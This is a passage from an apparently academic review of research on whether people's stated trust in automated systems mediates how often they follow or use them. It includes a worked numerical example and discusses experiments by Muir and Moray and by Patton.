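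A hypothetical example shows how mediation can coexist with a weak correlation. Suppose that raising a system's reliability from 60% to 90% adds two points to people's trust and 20 percentage points to how often they follow it. Suppose also that, with the same system, each extra point of trust adds three percentage points to how often people follow it.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the increase that passes through trust | 2 points × 3 | 6 percentage points |
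| Part that bypasses trust | 20 − 6 | 14 percentage points |
| Correlation among users of one system | 3 × 1 ÷ 20 | 0.15 |

The last row assumes that, among users of the same system, the standard deviation is one point for trust and 20 percentage points for the rate of following. Trust then carries 30% of the effect of reliability on following, but it accounts for only about 2% of the differences in following between those users, which come mostly from other things, such as self-confidence or impatience. Pooling equal numbers of people from the two systems would give a correlation of about 0.41 between trust and following.

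In the mediation experiments, the researchers controlled the system's reliability but not people's trust. Someone who notices many errors may give a low trust rating and also stop following the system, without the loss of trust causing the change in behaviour. Trust would then look like a mediator in the analysis even though it wasn't one, and a larger sample wouldn't fix this.

Researchers could avoid this problem by changing trust without changing the system. Lee and See mention a 1995 study in which people responded more slowly to an alarm that gave false warnings, but a rumour that understated its false-alarm rate counteracted the delay. That suggests reputation affects behaviour, but the rumour may have changed people's estimate of the alarm's accuracy rather than their attitude to it. If an experiment involving real choice and risk changed trust but not behaviour, that would be strong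 evidence against mediation.

### Whether better measures would close the gap

Some early research found a much closer link between trust and behaviour. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, reported a high correlation between how much operators trusted a simulated plant's automation and how much they used it. On this view, trust guides behaviour fairly closely, and later studies missed the link because they asked vague questions, tested too few people or measured only a single decision.

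That argument has some merit. Operators in the plant experiments could switch the automation on and off freely, and they gave repeated ratings as they gained experience. The matching principle and Chancey and colleagues' theory both imply that trust should predict behaviour well under those conditions. Lee and See add that small differences in trust can grow. Operators who leave an automatic controller off never see it work, so their trust cannot recover, while those who use it see it succeed and come to trust it more.

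But the plant experiments are weak evidence about differences between people. Each correlation that Patton's review takes from Muir and Moray's paper comes from only six people. Faults in the automation also change trust and use together, as in the earlier example of the two pooled groups. Correcting for measurement error does not make a correlation of 0.15 strong unless the measures are very unreliable.

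The results from the 41 people in Patton's third experiment are even harder to explain by poor measurement. Random errors in individual ratings largely cancel out in a group average, so they can't explain why use of the aid rose by at least 25 percentage points while average trust stayed the same. The questionnaire could also detect small changes, since it registered a difference of 0.15 points in trust in the group that worked with 28 ships and then 15. So something other than trust can change behaviour substantially, at least when people choose whether to switch on an aid.

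Adding ships changed both self-confidence and workload, so it is less certain which of them affected use of the alert. Patton's first experiment suggests it was self-confidence, because extra work there changed neither self-confidence nor use of the alert. But the extra work was in a different task from the one the alert helped with, which may be why it had no effect. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving people false feedback without changing the task, and by changing the task without giving feedback.

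It isn't yet clear whether stated trust and behaviour diverge because the questions are mismatched or because they are unreliable, since improving a questionnaire usually makes it both more specific and more consistent. The evidence is weakest on social motives. To show that people comply without trusting, researchers would need to measure trust before a robot makes a request, offer a real alternative and then watch what people do.
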